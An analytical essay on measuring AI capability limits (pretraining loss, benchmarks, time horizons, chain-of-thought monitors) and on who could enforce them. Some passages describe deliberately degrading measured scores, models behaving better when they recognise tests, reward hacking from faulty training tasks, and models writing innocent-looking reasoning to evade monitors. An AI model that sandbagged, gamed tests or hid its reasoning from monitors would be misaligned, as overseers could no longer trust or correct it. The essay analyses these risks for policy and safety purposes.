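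Kaplan mainly objects that pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. In the table above, o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o on the index with practically the same loss. GPT-4.5 scores 12 points less than o3, so a cap on loss that blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3 would have stopped the weaker model. Three of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, share a loss of 0.279 but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. thezvi had already made the same objection, writing that perplexity misses "at least half the picture".

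Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A developer can count on a model with a very good loss to be at least fairly capable, but a poor loss can't show that a model is within the limit people have set on its capabilities.

The amount of ability gained from a given reduction in loss also changes. METR found no acceleration in the capability index to match the recent faster fall in OpenAI's loss, 机器之心 reports. Either the gains in prediction had not yet carried over to finished models, or each further gain added less ability.

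Even as a measure of prediction, log-perplexity can favour the less accurate model, because it rewards well-judged confidence as well as correct answers. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of 45 per cent and a wrong one 55 per cent, its best guess is never right, and its loss is 0.80. If another model gives the correct token 90 per cent four times out of five and 1 per cent the fifth time, its best guess is right 80 per cent of the time, but its loss is 1.01 because the confident mistake adds so much. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows more generally that perplexity doesn't always select the more accurate model. This example is extreme, and perplexity and accuracy usually improve together in practice, but a judgement that a limit has been reached could depend on a difference in loss of only 0.02.

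### Goodhart's law

Kaplan's next objection is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a hospital's funding depends on short waiting lists, for example, staff may find ways to keep patients off the list without treating them sooner.

Most AI tests guard against cheating that makes a model look better than it is, because their designers expected developers to want high scores. A limit on AI reverses that incentive, since a developer close to the limit wants its model to look worse. Test questions that leak into the training data, a familiar problem with benchmarks, would then hurt the developer by raising the model's score. The danger is that the developer finds an easy way to make the model fail tests it could pass.

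A model's perplexity is easy to raise while keeping the model capable. Larsen and colleagues suggest a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but if it gave Z a probability of zero, its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter. Auditors would notice that trick. A less obvious version might give a probability of 10^(−20) to one token in every thousand. Each such token adds about 46 to the total error, which raises the average by 0.046. A model with a true log-perplexity of 0.68 would then score nearly 0.73 and pass a limit that forbids scores below 0.70.

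A company could end up with a worse loss without intending to cheat. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments towards the end of pretraining, which improves the loss, but they could change that schedule for ordinary technical reasons. They could also train a model to do something other than predict the next token, such as refine a whole passage at once. Kaplan argues that a worse loss does a company almost no commercial harm, since customers don't buy predictions of the next token. To score worse on an index of useful abilities, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie.

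Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, unless someone deliberately sabotages a model's score on a known text. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, then briefly train the model themselves to bring out abilities its developer may have hidden. That should catch the worst tricks, but auditors would still have to decide whether an unusual design was a trick.

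### What happens if only pretraining is capped

Kaplan also warns that if a cap covered only pretraining, developers would probably take smaller, cheaper pretrained models and apply much more reinforcement learning. He thinks this could be more dangerous, because a model under heavy optimisation learns to exploit any mistake in how a task awards success. Anthropic uses thousands of these training tasks, and faulty tasks caused some of its models' recent misbehaviour.

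As evidence, he gives the results of an automated audit of four recent models, on which a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. The models with the stronger pretraining behaved better. But Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests, as Kaplan acknowledges, so it may have behaved better only during tests. Four models from one company are also too few to show that stronger pretraining caused the difference. His argument about faulty training tasks is more convincing than the audit, since it doesn't depend on how the models behave when tested.

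Larsen and colleagues share Bostrom's worry that methods will keep improving while a limit holds. They call the unused progress overhang. If methods improve threefold a year and the limit lasts two years, a company that then abandons the limit can use its computers nine times as effectively, and its AI suddenly becomes more capable. A thief who stole the methods could make the same gain. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on pretraining methods. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build something smarter despite the limit.

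They still support the proposal because even a temporary limit gains time, and companies could add rules for reinforcement learning later. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks restricting which models developers may create is a bad way to slow AI. He prefers caps on compute or delays before companies deploy a new model. An overhang is worst when a limit ends suddenly, so his objection is weaker against a limit that developers lift gradually.

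### Benchmarks that run out

Benchmark scores reflect any gains from reinforcement learning, so they avoid Kaplan's first objection. But a single test soon stops being useful. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 86.4 per cent and GPT-4.1 90.2 per cent in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93, and a limit set at 95 would never have been reached. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in the company's current index and fourteen retired ones.

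Old scores can also mislead. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that the company dropped a leading programming test because some of its checks were faulty and its problems had leaked into training data.

The ECI is meant to remain useful after the individual tests in it no longer are. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes its method, item response theory, which examiners also use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty from the results. If several models took both an old test and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is, so a model that took only the new test can be placed on the same scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used the index to show, more clearly than any single test could have, that the best score began to rise about 90 per cent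 faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared.

The index still needs hard tests at the top. When a model answers nearly everything correctly, its results show that it is very capable, but they don't give the upper bound on its ability needed to tell whether it has reached a limit. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* makes this point about the safety policies under which companies justify releases partly by showing that the risk is below some level. One alternative is to test models on problems that nobody has solved. Solving one would be informative, but failing may only mean that the problem is impossible.

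Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made separate forecasts for models with basic tools and prompts and for models with carefully optimised ones. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal set-up but tested OpenAI's models only as the public gets them, so the gap between the companies on its index may be partly due to a difference in effort. A developer that wanted to stay under a limit could put less effort into testing.

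### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures AI ability by how long tasks take people. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI agent and estimates the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. An agent that completes 90 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of eight-hour tasks and 10 per cent of week-long tasks has a time horizon of eight hours. People can understand this measure without a theory of intelligence, and it relates directly to how long an AI system can work without a person stepping in.

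Whether a 50% success rate is high enough depends on the purpose. A company wouldn't give its accounts to an agent that fails half the time, but a criminal who can try a hundred times needs far less reliability. The measure also captures more than task length. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* points out that METR's short tasks tend to be easy, such as a web search, while its long ones also demand specialised knowledge. A model might therefore gain a longer horizon by learning more about machine learning, without getting any better at sustained work.

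Long tasks are also expensive to prepare. To time three people on each of 20 tasks that take a month, METR would have to pay for five years of skilled work. *The benchmarks have blinked first*, on the website Tokenfeed, reports that METR's tasks could no longer reliably measure Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026. So even if a limit of several months of human work were clearly defined, it might be impossible to check whether an AI had reached it.

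### Dangerous abilities and automated research

People mostly want limits because of particular dangers, and researchers can test for those directly. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes one method. Like Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, it compares people with and without a model's help, but it has novices act out the main steps of an attack instead of only planning it.

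Such trials are slow and usually small. If three of ten novices succeed without the model and five of ten with it, chance could easily explain the difference. A developer could also choose volunteers who make poor use of the model. More seriously, testers can only test for dangers they have already thought of. Pachocki argues for perplexity on these grounds, because a general measure can give warning of an ability nobody has listed.

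The share of AI research done by AI is the best measure of the runaway self-improvement that Amodei and Kaplan want to prevent, but it doesn't show how much faster research is going. If AI did 80 per cent of the work ten times faster and people did the rest at their usual pace, a project that used to take 100 days would take 28, 20 for the people and 8 for the AI, so research would go about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its 80 per cent instantly, research would go only five times faster. The work left to people limits the speed until almost none remains, and then the speed can rise abruptly, so a rule based on share alone would give little warning.

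When AI speeds researchers up at some tasks, they will also take on more of other tasks, as commenters on the blog of Redwood Research, a safety research group, point out. The commenters suggest surveying companies' engineers, but a survey would rely on impressions, and only the companies have better data. A company could also make its research look less automated by having an employee approve every step, even if nobody had time to understand the steps.

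### Measuring AI relative to people

OpenAI wants limits on how intelligent AI becomes "relative to people", but none of these measurements directly shows how the two compare. Compute has no human equivalent. Perplexity can be compared with human performance, but people are poor at guessing the next token. Language models overtook them at it years ago while remaining much worse at most jobs, so a perplexity limit of "no better than people" would have forbidden GPT-3.

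Time horizons come closer because they are measured in human hours, but they describe how much work an agent can do, not how well. An agent that takes a month to do a month's work has the same horizon as one that does it better in ten minutes. Testers could place people on the ECI scale by giving them the same tests, then measure how far above them a model scores. But like degrees Celsius, the scale has no natural zero, so it supports differences but not ratios. A model at 180 isn't 20 per cent more capable than a person at 150. A limit would have to be set as a number of points above some person's score, and examiners would need questions that they could mark but the best people couldn't answer.

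### Limiting AI to what people can monitor

Another possibility is to measure how well people can control a model instead of how intelligent it is. OpenAI's proposed first threshold would do this, and Pachocki gives "a successor to CoT monitors" as an example of the milestone he has in mind. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. A monitor, usually another model, reads it and reports anything suspicious.

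Testers could plant known misbehaviour among ordinary tasks and count how much of it a monitor catches. They would also need to set a maximum rate of false alarms, since a monitor could catch all misbehaviour by flagging every task. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a day and misbehave seriously in ten of them. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent tasks will, on average, miss one serious case every two days and give people about 1,000 false alarms a day to check. A company could commit to using only models for which its monitors do at least this well.

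Such a limit has real advantages. It covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and it rises only when oversight improves.

It has also become urgent, because written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, and it reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. This is the best argument for limiting pretraining after all. Kaplan accepts the evidence but answers that monitors grow stronger along with the models they watch. A stronger monitor can catch signs of misbehaviour in the text that a weaker one overlooks, but if the model never wrote them down, the monitor would have to judge by the model's actions.

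Goodhart's law applies here too. If developers train a model until the monitor stops flagging misbehaviour, the model may learn either to behave well or to misbehave while writing reasoning that looks innocent, and the test score improves in both cases. For the score to remain a useful measure, developers would have to keep the monitor's verdicts out of training. Tests that use planted misbehaviour are also limited, because a monitor that catches every trick its designers thought of may still miss a new one from a more capable model. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon know, how to get strong evidence that resuming development is safe.

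Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Developers would then have to agree how to combine these four measurements. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly showing that a limit had been reached, stopping work whenever any one of them did would be a mistake 34 per cent of the time. A rule that required all four would almost never stop work needlessly, but a developer could evade it by keeping just one measurement from reaching its limit, and loss would be the easiest to control.

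## Who could decide that AI is capable enough

A developer with perfect measurements of its models might conclude that they are capable enough and still train the next one, because a rival may not stop. A simple game-theory model shows when this happens and what would change it.

### When the answer depends on a rival

Two companies each choose whether to stop or to race. If both stop, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they spend more and take greater risks. A company that stops alone gets 0.

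Suppose two companies each choose whether to race or stop. If one stops, the other gets 4 by racing or 3 by stopping too. If one races, the other gets 1 by racing too or 0 by stopping. Both companies therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred to stop and get 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose a company that races alone gets only 2. A company that is sure its rival will stop now prefers to stop as well and get 3, but it will still race if it expects its rival to race.

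In the second game, it doesn't need to be certain that the rival will stop. If the rival stops with probability p, stopping yields 3p on average and racing yields 2p + (1 − p), so stopping is better when p is above one half. This threshold is harder to reach when several rivals must all stop. If each of four rivals independently has an 80 per cent chance of stopping, the chance that all four stop is only 41 per cent.

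Beliefs about winning and about risk determine which game the companies are in. If winning alone is worth 5 when all goes well and a disaster costs 10, racing alone is worth 4 on average when the risk of disaster is one in fifteen, but 2 when it is one in five. Two executives who value winning equally can therefore disagree about whether an agreement could hold if one thinks AI is more dangerous than the other does.

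If the risk is higher still, two racing companies might each expect a payoff below 0. A company should then stop even if its rival continues, provided that a second racer adds to the danger. Häggström judges Anthropic in roughly this way. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, also blames both competitors, and Curi and colleagues quote his accusation that they are "gambling with our lives".

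Verification matters because it reduces the expected gain from cheating. Suppose the companies in the first game agree to stop, but one secretly continues. If the other finds out in time, it starts racing again and both get 1. If the chance of discovery is q, the cheater's expected payoff is 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q, which is less than the 3 it would get by keeping the agreement when q is above one third. Inspectors who would catch half of all cheats could therefore turn the first game into the second.

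### The United States and China

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That puts p at zero, and if he is right, racing is the better choice in both games. He also said that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters", which values winning so highly that the United States would be in the first game. In ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), Trump describes the country as ahead of China "by a lot" and promises to keep it that way. A country with a long lead can delay somewhat and stay ahead, but Trump treats the lead as a reason to go on.

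Bessent may be right about what China will do but wrong about what it would do under an agreement. In the second game, if each government expects the other to race, both will race and see their expectations confirmed. Neither will learn whether the other would have stopped in return for a promise it could check. China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in 2025, so it evidently wants to help write the rules, but the proposal was not an offer to limit its own models.

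Aguirre questions the value of winning by arguing that no country could control a superintelligence. If both governments accepted this argument, they would be in the second game and would mainly need a way to check on each other. The evidence on whether they could do so is mixed. Advanced chips are scarce and large data centres are hard to hide, but leading models now need less training compute than many people assumed, so a secret project could be smaller than inspectors expect. If the American lead is as short as Amodei estimates, there is also little time to detect cheating and catch up.

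### What employees have said

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a joint statement, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta's AI work. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which later reached 1,171 signatures.

The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) starts from the companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. It warns that capability may then grow faster than people can understand or control it, and that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Its one request is that the US government support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

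The title of ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstates the request. The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. They also named no level of capability, so someone who wants to stop this year and someone who expects a slowdown will never be needed could both have signed.

In the game's terms, they described a situation in which nobody will stop alone, and they asked for better verification. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. He has a point, since a company can't count on its rivals to stop unless it knows they see the problem too. But common knowledge of the problem isn't nearly enough to make a company confident that the others will act on it. Schulman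 also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved.

Four months later, employees had doubts about models that already existed. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed anyone could safely release the companies' strongest internal models (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic answered that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, which is true if the model can break out or help build its successor. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

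The article does not show how common either opinion is, because "many" could mean fifty people or a majority. The signatories of the July statement chose to sign, so their number does not show how common their view is either. Still, employees are the only people outside management who see the strongest models every day, so their warnings deserve weight. But they are poorly placed to decide anything, because their employer can dismiss them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, citing their handling of sensitive information. The three dispute its account, and OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

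### Knowledge, legitimacy and force

Whoever decides that AI is capable enough needs to know what the models can do, have some right to choose for everyone else, and be able to make developers comply. No candidate is strong in all three.

| Decider | Knowledge | Legitimacy | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | The most about their own models, less about rivals' | Weak, since nobody elected them and they profit from going on | Full control of their own training, none of their rivals' |
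| National governments | Their own tests, and whatever companies disclose or the law obtains | Strong at home in a democracy, weaker abroad | Fines, halts and prison within their borders |
| International bodies | What member states let inspectors see | Agreement among governments | Little, unless members act |
| The public | Little about particular models, much about what people want | The strongest, since everyone bears the risk | Elections and boycotts, which are slow |

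The best case for leaving the decision to developers is that they know more about their own work than outsiders do. METR could assess Anthropic's rate of progress only because the company gave it access. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued the work its research agents did in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares, a figure an outsider could hardly have worked out.

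Developers also understand the methods and can foresee a rule's side effects, as Kaplan did for a cap on pretraining alone. The field changes so quickly that a legislature could spend two years writing a rule for systems that are no longer in use by the time it passes.

But the law can make developers share what they know. A drug company understands its new drug better than any official, yet it must submit its trial results and wait for a decision. Governments can also employ people who understand the subject, as Britain does at its AI Security Institute. The institute's directors told the prime minister, in a letter dated 29 November 2026 and quoted by Faisal, that there were "no known methods" for making a model act consistently as its developers intend.

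Technical knowledge also answers only part of the question. Engineers can estimate that a system has a one in a thousand chance of escaping control, but whether a faster cure for cancer is worth that chance depends on what people value, and engineers have no special authority on values. If a company's leaders decide, they choose for billions of people who would share the danger but might receive little of the profit.

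### The White House Accord

The US government's main response in 2026 left the decision with the companies. On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

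1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and makes sure that staff fix the problems.

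Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duty. According to its text, laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The layers resemble good practice in banking, and a company that followed them would probably notice problems sooner. Auditors can establish that a company watches its models closely, but the accord does not set a capability level at which the company would have to stop. The company's own directors make the final decision. The signatories' interests also favor further development. Nvidia, for example, signed the accord and sells chips for additional training runs.

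### Karpf's objection

Twelve days before the accord, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf attacked the idea of self-regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he grants that Amodei is sincere and that competition for profit makes the risks worse. But he objects that each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic, that the company can revise them once they get in its way, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

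Karpf focuses on the plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to have supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises junior posts at around $400,000 a year. An equally skilled evaluator earning a fifth of that would give up $960,000 over three years, and Karpf expects such people to apply eventually for jobs at the company they are supposed to check. He compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain its client Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

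Later events partly support him. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report in November, which a captured evaluator would probably not have done. But Anthropic decided which of METR's evidence to redact, and it can withdraw METR's access. The law Amodei proposed in November would address the complaint about legal force, but not the one about pay.

A proposal that benefits the company that makes it deserves close examination, but it may still be good. A safe airline, for example, would gain from strict safety laws. Karpf's argument is more convincing as a claim about who should have the final say. He cites the view of Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could already do more to hold AI companies liable for harm, so the government need not wait for the industry to design its own supervision.

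### Altman before the Security Council

Altman accepted much of this in public. On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", and that democratic processes and accountable governments must shape them. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026) reports that this was the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Altman asked for common standards for testing models, assessing risks and maintaining human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted companies to report incidents quickly.

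He argued that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Taken literally, this would end the development of frontier models, since nobody can reduce the risk to zero. His practical test was weaker, requiring only that companies make a strong case that a model will stay under human control before they train it. He did not say in the speech who would judge whether the case is strong.

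Altman also told the Council that OpenAI was not in a race that prevented it from slowing down. "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past," he said, and he promised to do so again. ABC News notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in the week or so after they first called for pacing.

### Three endgames

In October, Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The account comes from two people who knew what he said, and OpenAI has not published the proposals as a plan. The fullest retelling, in Chinese, is 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*.

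Altman prefers an international organisation that would enforce safety standards, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and has publicly favoured this idea since 2023. In Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*, he adds that such a body would have to respond rapidly as circumstances change. He called the second proposal the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. It would in effect merge the leading laboratories into something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and supply new models to the member countries.

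Under the third, the "Eliezer plan", the first company to achieve recursive self-improvement would use its wealth to deprive all other companies of computing power. Altman called this obviously bad and said he had included it for completeness. The name is unfair to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who mentioned melting GPUs only as an illustration.

Each of these endgames would settle who controls the development of AI, but none sets a level of capability at which development would end. If laboratories merged, they would no longer be racing each other and could stop without fear of losing to one another. However, the merged laboratory would also have no competitor to overtake it if it became careless, and its staff might have strong reasons to continue.

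The IAEA is a useful but awkward model. Its inspectors keep account of nuclear material and report violations to its board, which can refer cases to the Security Council, but the agency cannot force a state to comply. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. With AI, the two states that matter most, the United States and China, could each veto any action by the Council. An agency could still help them if they are in the second game, because its inspectors could give each government the confidence it needs in the other without having to punish anyone.

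Altman reportedly wants OpenAI to decide within a year which path to pursue, and told staff that it could not let competitors gain on it in the meantime. This is consistent with his September speech only if he thinks OpenAI can risk short delays on its own but not a long stop, which is roughly what its record suggests.

### Britain's compact

Britain is trying to build an agreement through the G20, the group of large economies that it chairs in 2027. In Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, Burnham presents the country as an honest broker. On 30 November he set out his aim, a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) lists four guardrails:

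- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the wrong hands.

Burnham said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape the future of AI. He has a better claim to legitimacy than any company, but some G20 governments were not freely elected. The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that the plan needs both the United States and China, but Trump has already rejected global regulation of AI.

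None of the guardrails limits capability, although the first could work as a release condition. If governments took the first one literally, they would have to stop the training of more capable models immediately, because Britain's own institute says nobody knows how to make a model act consistently as intended. Burnham has not drawn that conclusion. The institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, which could show how strictly he means that guardrail.

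According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the British government wants an international agreement before it introduces an AI law at home. Waiting avoids burdening British companies alone, but gives up a chance to lead by example. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British law would apply to at least one of the leading developers.

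### What the public and researchers want

AI is rarely a deciding issue in elections, so surveys are the best available evidence of what people want. In July 2023 YouGov polled 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger regulation. Of those polled, 72 per cent preferred slowing down AI development and 8 per cent preferred speeding it up. Eighty-two per cent did not trust technology executives to regulate AI.

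Gallup asked 3,128 American adults in spring 2025 to choose between two priorities. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent wanted development to go as fast as possible even with fewer rules. Someone who likes the present pace but fears for their medical records would also choose the rules, so the result doesn't show that 80 per cent want AI to slow down.

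In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults on both the pace of AI development and its goal. Sixty-four per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. These two groups both oppose developing it now, but they would disagree if scientists announced that they had the proof.

AI researchers are more evenly divided. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in autumn 2023 and asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower rate (including 5 per cent who chose "much slower"), 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. In the 2025 survey of researchers mentioned earlier, more respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible than supported it.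 The two results are compatible, because a person may want faster progress without wanting the fastest possible.

Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally. This removes competition between projects from the question, so the answers show what researchers would want if everyone slowed down together. Many of the same people might answer differently if asked whether the United States should slow down while China continues.

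The meaning of "current" has also changed. If progress is now twice as fast as it was, a researcher who chose the current rate in 2023 and still wants that rate would have to answer "slower" today. The polls are therefore good evidence that few Americans want AI developed regardless of the consequences, but weak evidence about any particular limit. None of them asked people what level of capability would be enough.

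### Outside evaluators with the force of law

Several proposals are meant to combine developers' knowledge with government authority. Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill that would require AI companies to undergo at least two independent safety assessments a year. According to 龙, the Commerce Department could halt the training or use of a model that might cause more than $1 billion in losses, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Evaluators would supply the evidence and an official would decide, which answers Karpf's point about bank supervisors.

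The trigger still needs a minimum probability, since almost any powerful technology might cause losses on that scale. A limit for each company might not be enough either, because an official who assessed each company separately could approve them all without considering their combined risk. If ten companies each ran an independent 1 per cent risk of such a disaster every year, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be almost 10 per cent.

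Zuckerberg and Huang oppose such rules because they think the rules would burden new developers most and protect established ones. To avoid this, Amodei would apply the law only to companies at or near the frontier. That protects small companies, but a challenger would face the full burden just as it became a serious competitor. Curi and colleagues quote another reason for suspicion from Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, who warns that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite".

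OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to open around the end of 2026. It would support evaluators inside the companies and standardise incident reporting. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) reports that the founders disagree about whether the authority should test models itself or leave testing to others. Who pays the testers matters at least as much. If each company hires its own testers, they will have the same reason to please their client that Arthur Andersen had. A government could instead charge every frontier developer a fee, use the money to pay evaluators close to industry salaries, and assign them to companies.
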